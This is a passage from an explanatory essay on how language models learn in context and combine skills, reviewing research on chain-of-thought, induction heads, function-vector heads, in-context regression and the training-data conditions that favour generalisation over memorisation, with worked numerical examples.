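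Much of the conclusion is already in the premises. A scaling law describes loss on text that was not in the training set, and by the counting argument most combinations of skills in such text are new. If loss on this text keeps falling, the model must be getting better at new combinations, but the theory doesn't explain how a network does this. Joining passages also seems a weak test of combining skills, since the two skills may come from unrelated texts. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that the theory covers only new text of the same kind as the training text.

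### Working out a combination from examples

With a few-shot prompt, the model also has to discover which operations to combine. In the Bayesian model of Xie and colleagues, a predictor can infer only concepts that had some probability in training. Hahn and Goyal (2023) loosen this restriction in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*. They assume that writers produce documents by combining operations according to a grammar. For example, a document might repeat the operation of naming a country and then its capital for several countries. The grammar assigns some probability to every combination it permits, including those no document has used, and assigns more to simpler combinations.

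A simplified case shows why a good predictor would then find the right combination. Suppose each task has three steps, each step uses one of ten operations, and all 1,000 possible tasks are equally likely. An ideal predictor must give the correct answers in a prompt a combined probability of at least 1/1,000, because the true task alone contributes that much. Whenever the answer it rates most probable is wrong, it must have given the correct one a probability of at most 1/2. Ten such mistakes would reduce the combined probability to 1/1,024 or less, so the predictor can make at most nine, however many examples follow.

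Hahn and Goyal prove a more general version:

total mistakes over n examples ≤ constant × (Rₙ + D)

Here D is the number of operations in the shortest relevant description of the task, and Rₙ is the extra complexity of repeating something n times instead of doing it once. Lists and similar constructions keep Rₙ small. In a language without them, a predictor would have little basis for continuing the pattern in a prompt. This fits the earlier finding that removing parallel structures from training text weakens in-context learning.

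The theorem describes an ideal predictor with unlimited data. To see whether real networks behave similarly, Hahn and Goyal trained transformers with up to 85 million weights on documents about an artificial world of 30 objects and ten functions that turn one object into another. They generated the documents with short random programs containing loops and conditions. The largest network became nearly perfect at tasks with few parts, such as identifying a function from examples and applying it. Tasks with more parts tended to need longer prompts, as the theorem predicts. The networks could also combine two functions that had never occurred in the same training document. A network trained on data modelled on GINC, the five-concept language of Xie and colleagues, could not do the test tasks. But even the networks trained on the programs' output were only somewhat better than chance at tasks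 that required sorting pairs of objects into two classes.

### Long chains of steps

Finding the right operations doesn't help much if the model can't carry them out reliably. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about picking numbers from a list. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. As the problems grew, accuracy fell to nearly zero. These scores are now out of date, but the paper also examines why the models failed.

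To test whether the models needed more training, the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included the written steps. Continuing the training long after accuracy had levelled off, at a cost of up to $50,000, made no difference.

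The researchers also found that the partial calculations behind correct answers appeared in the training data much more often than those behind wrong answers. They conclude that the models match pieces of a problem to stored pieces and don't learn the general method. In one setting, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working with at least one error, so the working can't have been the only source of those answers. The link with frequency is weaker evidence, as it was with common and rare numbers.

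Dziri and colleagues also argue that errors build up over many steps, as in decoding a cipher letter by letter. If each step has a probability ε of going wrong, and the model has a probability c of getting back to the right value after a mistake, the chance of being right after many steps tends towards at most

c / (c + ε)

They assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate value rarely leads to the right answer by luck. A model that checks its work could have a much larger c. With ε at 0.01 and c at 0.09, accuracy levels off at 90%, no matter how long the chain is. Even without correction, a model that is 99.9% reliable per step completes a hundred steps correctly about 90% of the time. The argument explains why accuracy falls with depth in an unreliable model that doesn't check itself, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on how many steps a model can combine.

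### Why writing out the steps helps

Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, reported that adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer greatly improved accuracy on arithmetic, symbolic and logical problems. The prompt contained no solved examples, and the sentence was the same for every problem, so it can't have taught the model how to solve any of them. It presumably made the model continue with a worked solution. This doesn't explain why a worked solution should be more accurate, even though its steps add no new information about the world.

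Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute the benefit of step-by-step reasoning to gaps in the training text. An encyclopedia's page on France names its capital, and the page on Paris describes the city's climate, but perhaps neither page discusses that climate in connection with France. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections it learned well, from France to Paris and from Paris to its climate. Answering directly would require a connection from France to the climate of Paris, which rarely appeared in the training text.

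In terms of probability, suppose the training text shows A together with B, and B together with C, but never A with C. If A affects C only through B, then

p(C | A) = sum over values of B of p(C | B) × p(B | A)

Suppose B is true 90% of the time when A is true, and 50% of the time overall. Suppose also that C is true 80% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when B is false. Given A, the correct probability of C is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that can't connect A with C directly may fall back on C's overall probability, 0.45. It can get close to 0.73 by generating a value for B first and averaging over several attempts.

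Prystawski and colleagues tested this with artificial networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. They trained transformers on samples that each contained only a small neighbourhood of related variables, and kept the two members of 25 strongly related pairs from ever appearing in the same sample. The transformers predicted one member of such a pair from the other significantly better if they first generated intermediate variables. They did almost as well when they selected these variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. Generating intermediate variables also helped little when each training sample contained nearly all the variables, or when the neighbourhoods contained variables with little influence on one another.

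Direct predictions were already nearly perfect for pairs that had appeared together in training. Direct prediction could also catch up on the withheld pairs if the researchers restored them and trained on nearly complete samples, but this took more than three times as much training. Intermediate steps are therefore most useful when the training text covers the links of a chain but not its two ends together. These experiments used chains of simple probabilities, and the researchers caution that the findings apply less to prompts that include worked examples.

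Hahn and Goyal's theory suggests a separate benefit for those prompts. In the case with three of ten operations, examples that show the intermediate results let the predictor identify each operation separately. It can then make at most three mistakes on each step, because four would bring the combined probability below 1/10. In the worst case, the mistakes all fall on different examples and nine answers are wrong. More often, the mistakes would fall together on the early examples, before any operation is clear, so fewer answers would be wrong. The benefit disappears if the steps come after the answer, because the model then has to identify the whole combination at once.

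### Chains unlike those in training

The steps a model writes could also be an imitation of worked solutions in its training text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports experiments with language models trained from scratch in an artificial environment. The models' reasoning broke down when the task, the length of the chain of steps or the format of the question went beyond the training data. The paper concludes that the models produce chains resembling those they were trained on. However, these models were trained on far fewer lengths and formats than a model trained on the web, so we can't tell from these experiments where a large model's reasoning would break down.

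*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) makes a broader argument about rules that apply at any depth, such as the nesting of phrases inside phrases. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it can match such a rule only up to some depth. The paper cites the model T5, which learned to parse nested phrases only as deep as those in its extra training data. It infers that no benchmark score can show that a model has learned the rule, since every benchmark is finite.

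That conclusion is correct but proves less than it seems to, because no finite exam can show that a person would correctly multiply numbers of every length either. A finite test can show whether a model handles combinations missing from its training text, up to a stated depth. In addition, the limit on depth applies to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its steps makes another pass for every token, so its total computation can grow with the problem.

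Some networks do generalise to problems longer than those they trained on. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), transformers trained on problems of at most four steps generalised to problems of up to eleven, although they learned through reinforcement learning. These results conflict less than their titles suggest, because "outside the training data" can mean either a new arrangement of familiar parts or a part that the network never trained on.

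### Trivial parts and a difficult whole

Parity puzzles can separate the two. The input is a row of 0s and 1s, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the digits in certain secret positions are 1s. If the secret positions are 2, 3 and 5, the input 01101 has a 1 in all three, so the answer is 1. A prompt shows inputs with their answers, and the model has to work out the positions. Each step is trivial, because it only requires reading a digit and updating whether the count of 1s so far is odd, which here gives 1, 0, 1. The whole task is difficult because someone who knows all but one of the secret digits of a random input still has only an even chance of guessing the answer, so associations between single digits and answers are useless.

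In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on some choices of secret positions and tested them on others. With ten digits and two secret positions, there are 45 possible tasks. When the examples showed only the final answers, the transformers did little better than chance on new tasks, no matter how many other tasks they had trained on. When the examples also showed the running totals, accuracy on new tasks became nearly perfect.

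The researchers explain this by counting parts. With T steps and D possible operations at each, there are D^T possible tasks but only D × T parts. Suppose each task is to translate a word into Indonesian, French or German, then write it in capitals, backwards or twice. Three of the nine possible tasks can contain every part: Indonesian in capitals, French backwards and German twice. With ten steps and three options at each, there are 59,049 possible tasks, and three well-chosen ones still contain every part.

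With randomly chosen training tasks, the theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues requires

number of training tasks ≥ D × ln(100 × D × T)

The chance that this many tasks all leave out one particular part is at most 1/(100 × D × T). Since there are D × T parts, the chance that at least one part is missing is at most 1%. For 15 digits and seven secret positions, the formula gives 139 tasks. In the experiment, 122 of the 6,435 possible tasks were enough for more than 95% accuracy on new ones. About the same number was needed with three secret positions, even though there were only 455 possible tasks.

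The researchers then deliberately skewed the choice of training tasks, using ten digits and three secret positions. When they removed every task that used both position 4 and position 6, the network still got 96.2% right on tasks with that pair. When they removed every task whose second secret position was 5, accuracy on those tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing. The network had practised with position 5 in the first and third steps, but this didn't carry over to the second. For this network, using position 5 in the second step was a separate operation it had never learned, although to a person it looks like the same operation in a new place.

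Networks can sometimes combine operations without writing out the steps. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) used a calculation with two secret numbers, a and b. The network had to raise a to the power x, raise b to the power of the result, and give the remainder after dividing by 59. If a is 2, b is 6 and x is 2, then 2² is 4, 6⁴ is 1,296 and the answer is 57. Each prompt first showed examples of the two exponentials separately. The network then often answered the first combined problem correctly, although it had never trained on that pair of secret numbers.

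Lee and colleagues could read the intermediate value from the network's middle layers, which suggests that the network carried out the steps internally. The network failed when the separate examples used the wrong secret numbers. Another network, whose training prompts contained many more combined problems, relied partly on the combined problems and improved slightly even when the separate examples were misleading. A network can therefore do the same calculation by combining parts or by fitting the whole directly, depending on the prompts it trained on.

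On this evidence, a combination is a new task if it is absent from the training data and its answer doesn't follow from any one part alone. Solving an unseen parity puzzle meets both conditions, but translating "pangolin" after learning to translate other animals doesn't, because the single step is familiar. Even the parity task is new only to a limited extent, since the training examples had shown the network how to keep a running total and it only had to find the positions.

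Calling a model's work "only" recombination is a weak objection. Every computer program is a sequence of instructions from a short list, and most of the difficulty of programming is in choosing the sequence. Choosing between the endings "-mo" and "-ti" could also count as combining two operations, judging an animal's size and attaching a suffix. But a model that knows both operations must still work out from the examples that size decides the suffix, and which ending goes with which size.

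## Learning a new rule from the examples in the prompt

To discover from four examples that size decides between "-mo" and "-ti", a model needs some way of fitting rules to examples. According to the learning-algorithm explanation, next-token training produced a general procedure for fitting rules, even rules that no training document followed, because that procedure helps the model predict such varied text.

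Suppose a prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output that goes with 3. A model limited to the rules "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 5" can at best pick the closer one and answer 3. More examples of the same kind only raise the probability it assigns to this wrong answer. A model that calculates the multiplier from the pairs answers 6, even if the multiplier was never 2 in training.

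*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that least squares, the standard way to fit a line, meets this description of an in-context learner because it takes a set of pairs and a query and returns a prediction. A transformer is unusual because it can learn such a method by training on many sets of examples, without a programmer writing it.

It is hard to settle by theory whether a language model has learned a new rule from the examples in its prompt. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, assumed, like Xie and colleagues, that the training data are a mixture of hidden tasks. They proved that a model can then pick up any of these tasks from a limited number of examples, even though the prompt looks quite unlike the training data. They concluded that the examples do more to identify the task than to teach it. But every task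 in their prompts was already in the mixture, so the theorem is little evidence of whether a model can learn rules from outside it.

### Copying what came next

The simplest known circuit that learns something from a prompt is the induction head. It completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]: if token B followed token A earlier in the text, B becomes more likely when A appears again. Take the invented words "vosk tarim, lunt ebrak, vosk", and suppose that each is one token. Two attention heads in different layers work together:

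1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "tarim" then contains a record that "vosk" came just before.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the final "vosk" with these records and finds the match at "tarim".
3. The induction head copies "tarim" to the end of the prompt, which raises its probability as the next token.

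The circuit needs at least two layers, because the induction head uses what the previous-token head has written. The circuit doesn't depend on which tokens are involved. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a symmetry, meaning that the same mechanism still gives the right answer if we consistently replace every token with another. A network that relies only on how tokens relate to each other can handle tokens that were absent from its training data.

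This is learning in a narrow sense, since no stored text pairs "vosk" with "tarim". But strict copying can only repeat what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. After "dog anjing-mo, elephant gajah-ti", it can't complete "mouse", because "mouse" hasn't appeared before.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that most in-context learning in large models is carried out by looser versions of the circuit, which match similar tokens instead of identical ones. They compare this to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which answers a new case by finding the most similar old one. How well the matching works depends on which similarities the earlier layers represent. If those layers represent animals mainly by size, the nearest neighbours of "mouse" are the small animals, and the head copies "-mo". If they mainly represent whether an animal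 lives in a house, "mouse" might still match "cat", but "cow" might not match "horse".

The team found a head that did something like this in a model with 13 billion weights. They wrote lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. When the model predicted the number, this head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type as the current one. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current line but belonged to another type. The same head also copied repeated sequences of random tokens, so it met the strict definition of an induction head. The team describe such examples as anecdotal, but the examples make it plausible that copying circuits can also perform other tasks.

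### The evidence from training and from disabling heads

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many stages of training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which is how much the additional context helps. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 as the models processed roughly their third to fifth billion tokens of training text. It then stayed about the same for the rest of training.

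Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form them, never improved much. The changes in individual predictions also fitted the explanation. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, so the researchers also tested whether one produces the other. They altered the architecture so that a single head could match on the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models did learn in context, and deeper models began to do so earlier in training. The researchers also disabled individual heads in small models and found that, in those made only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning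 came from the induction heads.

The evidence was weaker for large models. The team did not disable heads in their full-scale models, and they acknowledge that other circuits needing several layers might form during the same period of training. Their measure is also very broad, because a model can reduce its loss on the 500th token by repeating a character's name, which doesn't require inferring a rule from examples.

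### Heads that carry the task

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads also matter for few-shot prompts. They compared these heads with function-vector heads, whose output can make a model perform a task when researchers insert it into another prompt. They studied 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, using 19 test tasks and ten examples per prompt. They disabled a head by replacing its output with its average output.

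Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven models, the top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap, and in the others they overlapped by 5 to 15%. However, heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so disabling induction heads might hurt performance only because it also disables some function-vector heads.

When the researchers disabled induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell about as little as when they disabled random heads. When they disabled function-vector heads but spared the top induction heads, accuracy still dropped substantially. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model disabling either kind had similar effects. In all but the small models, disabling induction heads did more than disabling function-vector heads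 to reduce Olsson's measure, the benefit of a longer context. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things and called both "in-context learning".

In the Pythia models, which have public copies from many stages of training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none became induction heads later. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps the model develop a more abstract mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, with the copying becoming harder to detect as the heads develop other functions. That would not easily explain why function-vector heads with low induction scores matter so much.

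These results don't show that function-vector heads fit new rules to the examples in a prompt. Most of the test tasks came from the original work on function vectors or were adapted from it, and they included tasks that a model could well have learned in training. Heads that carry information about an already learned task to where the model uses it would produce the same results. An experiment with newly invented rules might rank the heads differently.

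A single answer may also depend on several mechanisms. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained small transformers on series of points, where each series followed its own hidden rule. The series interrupted one another, and an arbitrary label marked which one was about to resume. A network has to use the label to predict the first point after it, but for later points it can identify the series from the point it has just received.

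The networks learned to continue a resumed series much earlier in training than to restart one from its label, and they used separate circuits for the two tasks. OLMo, a language model with public training checkpoints, showed a similar gap. On a translation task with examples in the prompt, it could produce the second token of an answer, given the first, before it could reliably produce the first.

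### Networks trained to fit functions

In ordinary text, nobody can list the rules that a model has already met. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by training transformers on nothing but mathematical functions. Each input x was a list of 20 random numbers, and the output was a weighted sum of them:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

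Every training prompt used a new random set of multipliers w. The transformer received input-output pairs and had to predict the output for a new input. Twenty pairs are enough to calculate the multipliers exactly, so least squares makes no error from then on. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40.

Memorizing the multipliers seen in training can't explain this. The network was trained on 32 million sets of them, but even the best match for a new problem would give an error of about 0.2. The network did nearly as well when trained on only 10,000 sets, even though the best match would then give an error of about 0.5. It also did well when the query came from a different region of the input space from the examples, where a nearest-neighbour method would do badly.

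The learned method had limits that least squares doesn't have. When the researchers tripled the size of the inputs, the error after 40 pairs rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. The network had learned a procedure that worked on new functions of the same kind as those in training, with inputs of roughly the same size.

Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on other kinds of function, including small decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. With 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, while XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees, had an error of 0.62. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when the researchers gave it only the signs of the inputs, which were all the trees depended on. The transformer still had an advantage, because it had trained on trees of exactly this shape and could exploit what they had in common.

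Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, asked which method such networks use. On problems with eight multipliers and no noise, a 16-layer transformer's predictions nearly matched those of least squares and differed much more from those of nearest neighbours or a single step of gradient descent. When there were too few examples to determine the multipliers, its predictions agreed with those of the version of least squares that chooses the smallest multipliers that fit the examples.

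The researchers then added noise to the outputs. The best predictor now has to allow for the chance that the examples are misleading. For a single multiplier that is zero on average across tasks, it uses

w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x² + noise variance / variance of w across tasks)

In the example with (1, 2) and (2, 4), the sums are 10 and 5. With no noise, w is 2 and the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. If the noise is as variable as the multipliers, w is 10/6 and the prediction is 5. The transformer's behaviour changed with the amount of noise, in line with this formula.

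The formula is also the exact Bayesian answer, so "task inference" and "learning" describe the same behaviour in these networks. The prior covers infinitely many sets of multipliers. No network can store them all and compare them one by one, so it has to calculate the answer that weighing them all would give.

The calculation the network performed depended on its size. Networks with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Those with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large multipliers, and those with eight or more resembled plain least squares. The researchers also recovered intermediate results from the activations. The sum of x × y became readable at around layer 7 and the fitted multipliers at around layer 12, which is the order in which a textbook method would need them. They describe this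 evidence as preliminary, and the network doesn't necessarily use every quantity that can be read from its activations.

### Attention as a step of gradient descent

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss changes with each weight, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can do the same arithmetic on a tiny model that exists only in its activations, without changing the transformer's own weights.

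For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the tiny model is a single multiplier w, starting at 0. Take the loss to be half the summed squared error, and the step size to be 0.2:

loss = ½ × [(1 × w − 2)² + (2 × w − 4)²]

slope at w = 0: (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10

new w = 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2

prediction for 3 = 2 × 3 = 6

Now take a layer of linear attention. Ordinary attention uses a function called softmax to turn its relevance scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and linear attention leaves this out. Each example supplies a key, here its x, and a value, here its y. The score of an example is its key times the query, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by their scores. With a scaling factor of 0.2, the layer gives

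0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

The results match because both methods do the same calculation in a different order. One step of gradient descent adds up y × x over the examples and then multiplies the total by the query, while linear attention multiplies each y × x by the query and then adds up the products. As long as w starts at 0, the results are equal for any examples, query and step size.

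A single step reached the right multiplier only because 0.2 happened to be the ideal step size for these examples. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 1 and the prediction is 3. Another layer can take another step. The first layer also updates the examples, replacing each output with the part that w = 1 fails to explain, which is 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Applying the same operation to these remainders gives

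0.1 × (1×1×3 + 2×2×3) = 1.5

This raises the prediction to 4.5, the same value a second step of gradient descent would give. More layers would bring it closer to 6.

Training can find such weights without their being set by hand. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems, its weights matched the construction, and its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) helps explain this result by proving that one step is the best that a single layer of this kind can do. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, deeper networks learned to do better than plain gradient descent by also correcting for the shape of the loss.

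The construction assumes that each x is already joined to its y in one token. In a real prompt they are separate, and von Oswald's team found evidence that trained transformers first combine them. The previous-token head of an induction circuit combines neighbouring tokens in a similar way, and the team suggests that induction heads might be a special case of learning by gradient descent.

Ordinary attention is harder to fit to this account. In the example, the scores are 3 and 6, and softmax turns them into shares of about 5% and 95%. The output is the average of the values 2 and 4 weighted by those shares, about 3.9, and no set of shares could raise it to 6 without further processing. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the account to softmax attention and to classification, where it argues that transformers may use kernel gradient descent, a form of gradient descent that can fit curved boundaries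 as well as straight ones.

### Do language models do this?

The researchers trained the networks in these experiments on sequences of examples from the same family of functions they later tested them on, so the training objective directly rewarded a learning algorithm. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task from the claim that the weights produced by training on text do so. The regression experiments support only the first claim, and Garg and colleagues likewise leave open how far language models learn in this way.

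Shen and colleagues examined LLaMA-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights. The hand-built solution would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some of its attention matrices to be zero, but the real matrices had far fewer zeros. This is not a strong objection by itself because, as von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out, their solution isn't unique. Only certain products of the matrices have to match, so a network could represent the same calculation in different coordinates with few zeros.

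The order of the examples is a better test. In the worked example, the two contributions to the prediction are 1.2 and 4.8, which add up to 6 in either order. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples never depends on their order. But LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when the researchers presented the same eight news articles and topic labels in ten different orders. The researchers also found that fine-tuning models on the examples by gradient descent changed their output probabilities differently from prompting, and that the differences varied with the dataset and the number of examples. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

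*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) points out that when a model processes examples in a prompt, each layer's computation depends only on the layers below it. In fine-tuning by gradient descent, error signals travel back from the output, so the change to a low layer also depends on the layers above it. The paper also reports that untrained networks, which can't learn from a prompt, scored about as well as trained ones on measures of similarity to gradient descent. High scores on those measures were therefore poor evidence that models learn from a prompt by gradient descent. A modified form of gradient descent, in which each layer's update depends only on the layers below it, matched in-context learning better.

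A defender of the gradient-descent account can reply that most of these studies compare prompting with fine-tuning all or part of the language model, while von Oswald's account concerns a much smaller model inside the activations. A transformer might update that small model by gradient descent without imitating any change to its own weights. The reply is fair, but it makes the account hard to test in a language model, because nobody knows what the small model would be for a task such as translation.

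Learning from examples doesn't require gradient descent. Akyürek's deeper networks behaved like least squares instead, and a nearest-neighbour method learns from examples without adjusting any multipliers. Language models could still fit new rules by some other method even if the gradient-descent account were refuted, so researchers have also tested for learning by its effects on behaviour.

### Reversed and meaningless labels

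Researchers can separate task recognition from task learning by changing the labels in the examples. Reversed labels, unlike random ones, give the model a definite rule to learn that conflicts with what it already knows, such as marking every favourable film review "negative".

Suppose a model can judge 90% of reviews correctly. Its answers on new reviews will agree with the reversed rule 10% of the time if it ignores the reversed examples, and 90% of the time if it learns the reversal. A score near 50% suggests that the examples disrupted its judgments without teaching it the new rule.

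*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) applied this test to several families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Small models mostly ignored the reversed labels and gave the familiar answers. Large models could follow the reversed labels, although they presumably had a firmer grasp of the usual meaning. The ability to use unrelated labels, such as "foo" and "bar", also appeared mainly in large models. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern with arbitrary symbols, where learning improved with model size but recognition hardly did.

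Wei's team found that instruction tuning made models better at learning which label went with which input, but increased their reliance on the labels' familiar meanings even more. A chat assistant that fails to follow reversed labels may therefore come from a base model that would follow them.

A model that already sorts reviews by sentiment has very little to learn when the labels are reversed, because the examples only have to show which of two possible assignments is in use. Four labels can be assigned in 24 ways, which is still few. The list with "-mo" and "-ti" requires more learning, because the model must also identify size as the relevant property. In the regression experiments, there were infinitely many possible rules. Success with reversed labels shows that the examples' labels can override an association learned in training, but task inference could still explain it if "give the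 opposite answer" is among the tasks the model had already learned.

These models are now several generations old. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) tested newer ones with a method that makes it harder to rely on recognition. The researchers replaced some words in the examples and the query with unrelated words. In one version, each word always had the same replacement, so a model could in principle work out the code from the prompt. In the other, the replacements followed no reversible code. Both versions garble the text, so only learning should make the consistent one easier. Models did better on the consistent version, on all four datasets and with all six models, but the advantage was small.

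The results were clearer for invented rules in the study that compared language models with models of DNA. The accuracy of base models kept rising as the number of examples in the prompt increased, up to 128. This is consistent with the models using a learning algorithm, but a model that already knew the individual operations could also improve by using the examples to narrow down which combination of them was needed.

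In the broadest behavioural study, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but that only experiments can show how well it works. De Wynter varied the examples, the wording and style of the prompt, and how far the test problems departed from the examples, while accounting for memorisation. With enough examples, accuracy depended little on the choice of model or the style of the prompt. But it differed widely between formally similar tasks and fell when the test problems came from a different distribution than the examples, especially with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that models learn effectively from examples but have a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks.

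An ideal learning algorithm would do about equally well on tasks with the same formal structure. The uneven scores are consistent with a model that has several partial methods, each of which works on certain kinds of pattern. Some of these methods would copy, some would match by similarity, and some would come closer to fitting a rule to the examples. The scores could also be uneven if the model had one general method but represented some inputs badly, as GPT-3 seems to have done with the letters inside words.

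Current assistants complicate the test further, because many can write out hypotheses and check them against the examples before answering. If such a model completes the list with "tikus-mo", it may have found the rule through written reasoning it learned to do in later training. To find out whether next-token prediction alone produced the ability, researchers have to give the list to a base model and have it answer without writing out any reasoning first.

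## How the training data decides between recall and generalisation

Whether next-token training produces a model that can fit new rules probably depends on the training text. To test this, researchers can train small networks on artificial data and vary one property of the data at a time, which they can't do with the web. The most useful experiments set a task that a network can do either by storing answers in its weights or by working them out from the context. Both methods give correct answers during training, so the researchers then test the network on prompts where the two methods give different answers.

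### Clusters, rare items and changing labels

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight characters, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth character whose label the network had to predict. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. In sequences the researchers call bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead copy its label from there.

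To test for in-context learning, the researchers showed a network four drawings of each of two characters that had never appeared in training, labelled the characters 0 and 1, and asked it to label another drawing of one of them. To test memory, they asked it to label a character from training that was absent from the context.

Networks trained on a larger share of bursty sequences learned better from the context and remembered fewer labels. When 90% of sequences were bursty, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800, had the same effect. So did giving each character several possible labels, as long as its label stayed the same within a sequence. The researchers were surprised to find that more varied handwriting also favoured learning from the context, because it hampered memorising more.

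Ordinary text has similar properties. A surname may be absent from most documents and then appear ten times in one. A word such as "bank" can mean different things in different documents but usually keeps one meaning within a document.

In most of these experiments, a network either memorised or learned from the context. Language models do both, perhaps partly because some words are much more common than others. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the xth most common character proportional to 1/x^α. When α is 1, the hundredth most common character appears a hundredth as often as the most common. Networks trained on such data memorised the ten most common characters and also learned new ones from the context, but never memorised the rare ones. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula, with α close to 1. The match may be a coincidence, since the best value could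 differ under other training conditions, but the experiment suggests how one model could store "gajah" in its weights and still take an invented ending from its prompt.

Recurrent networks trained on the same sequences never learned from the context, although a recurrent network did better than the transformers on GINC, the artificial language of Xie and colleagues. GINC requires a network to recognise one of five familiar concepts, which it can do by keeping a running summary. The character task instead requires it to find the earlier image that matches a new one and retrieve the label beside it, which is much easier with attention.

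### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether networks learn to fit rules, which is more complex than copying a label. Each rule multiplied eight numbers by a set of multipliers and added up the results, with some noise. Garg and colleagues had used a new set of multipliers in every training prompt. Raventós and colleagues instead drew a fixed number of sets, reused them throughout training, and then tested the networks on new sets.

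They compared each network with two ideal predictors. One assumes that the multipliers in the prompt are one of the stored sets. It averages over the stored sets, weighting each one by how well it fits the examples:

weight of a stored set ∝ exp(−total squared error on the examples / (2 × noise variance))

One ideal predictor has the lowest possible average training loss. The other is ridge regression, which calculates the multipliers from the examples and is the best method for new sets.

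For the earlier pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), stored multipliers of 1 and 5 give squared errors of 5 and 45. With a noise variance of 0.25, as in the experiments, the weights are proportional to e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻⁹⁰, so almost all the weight goes to the multiplier 1. For an input of 3, this predictor therefore predicts 3, while ridge regression predicts 5.7 if the multipliers vary across tasks with a variance of 1.

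Networks trained on up to about 64 sets behaved like the stored-set predictor and did badly on new problems. With more sets, they moved towards ridge regression. Training on more examples from the same sets made the networks more like the stored-set predictor when the number of sets was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, it made them more like ridge regression, even though ridge regression has a higher training loss. Networks just above the threshold did about as well as ridge regression on new problems.

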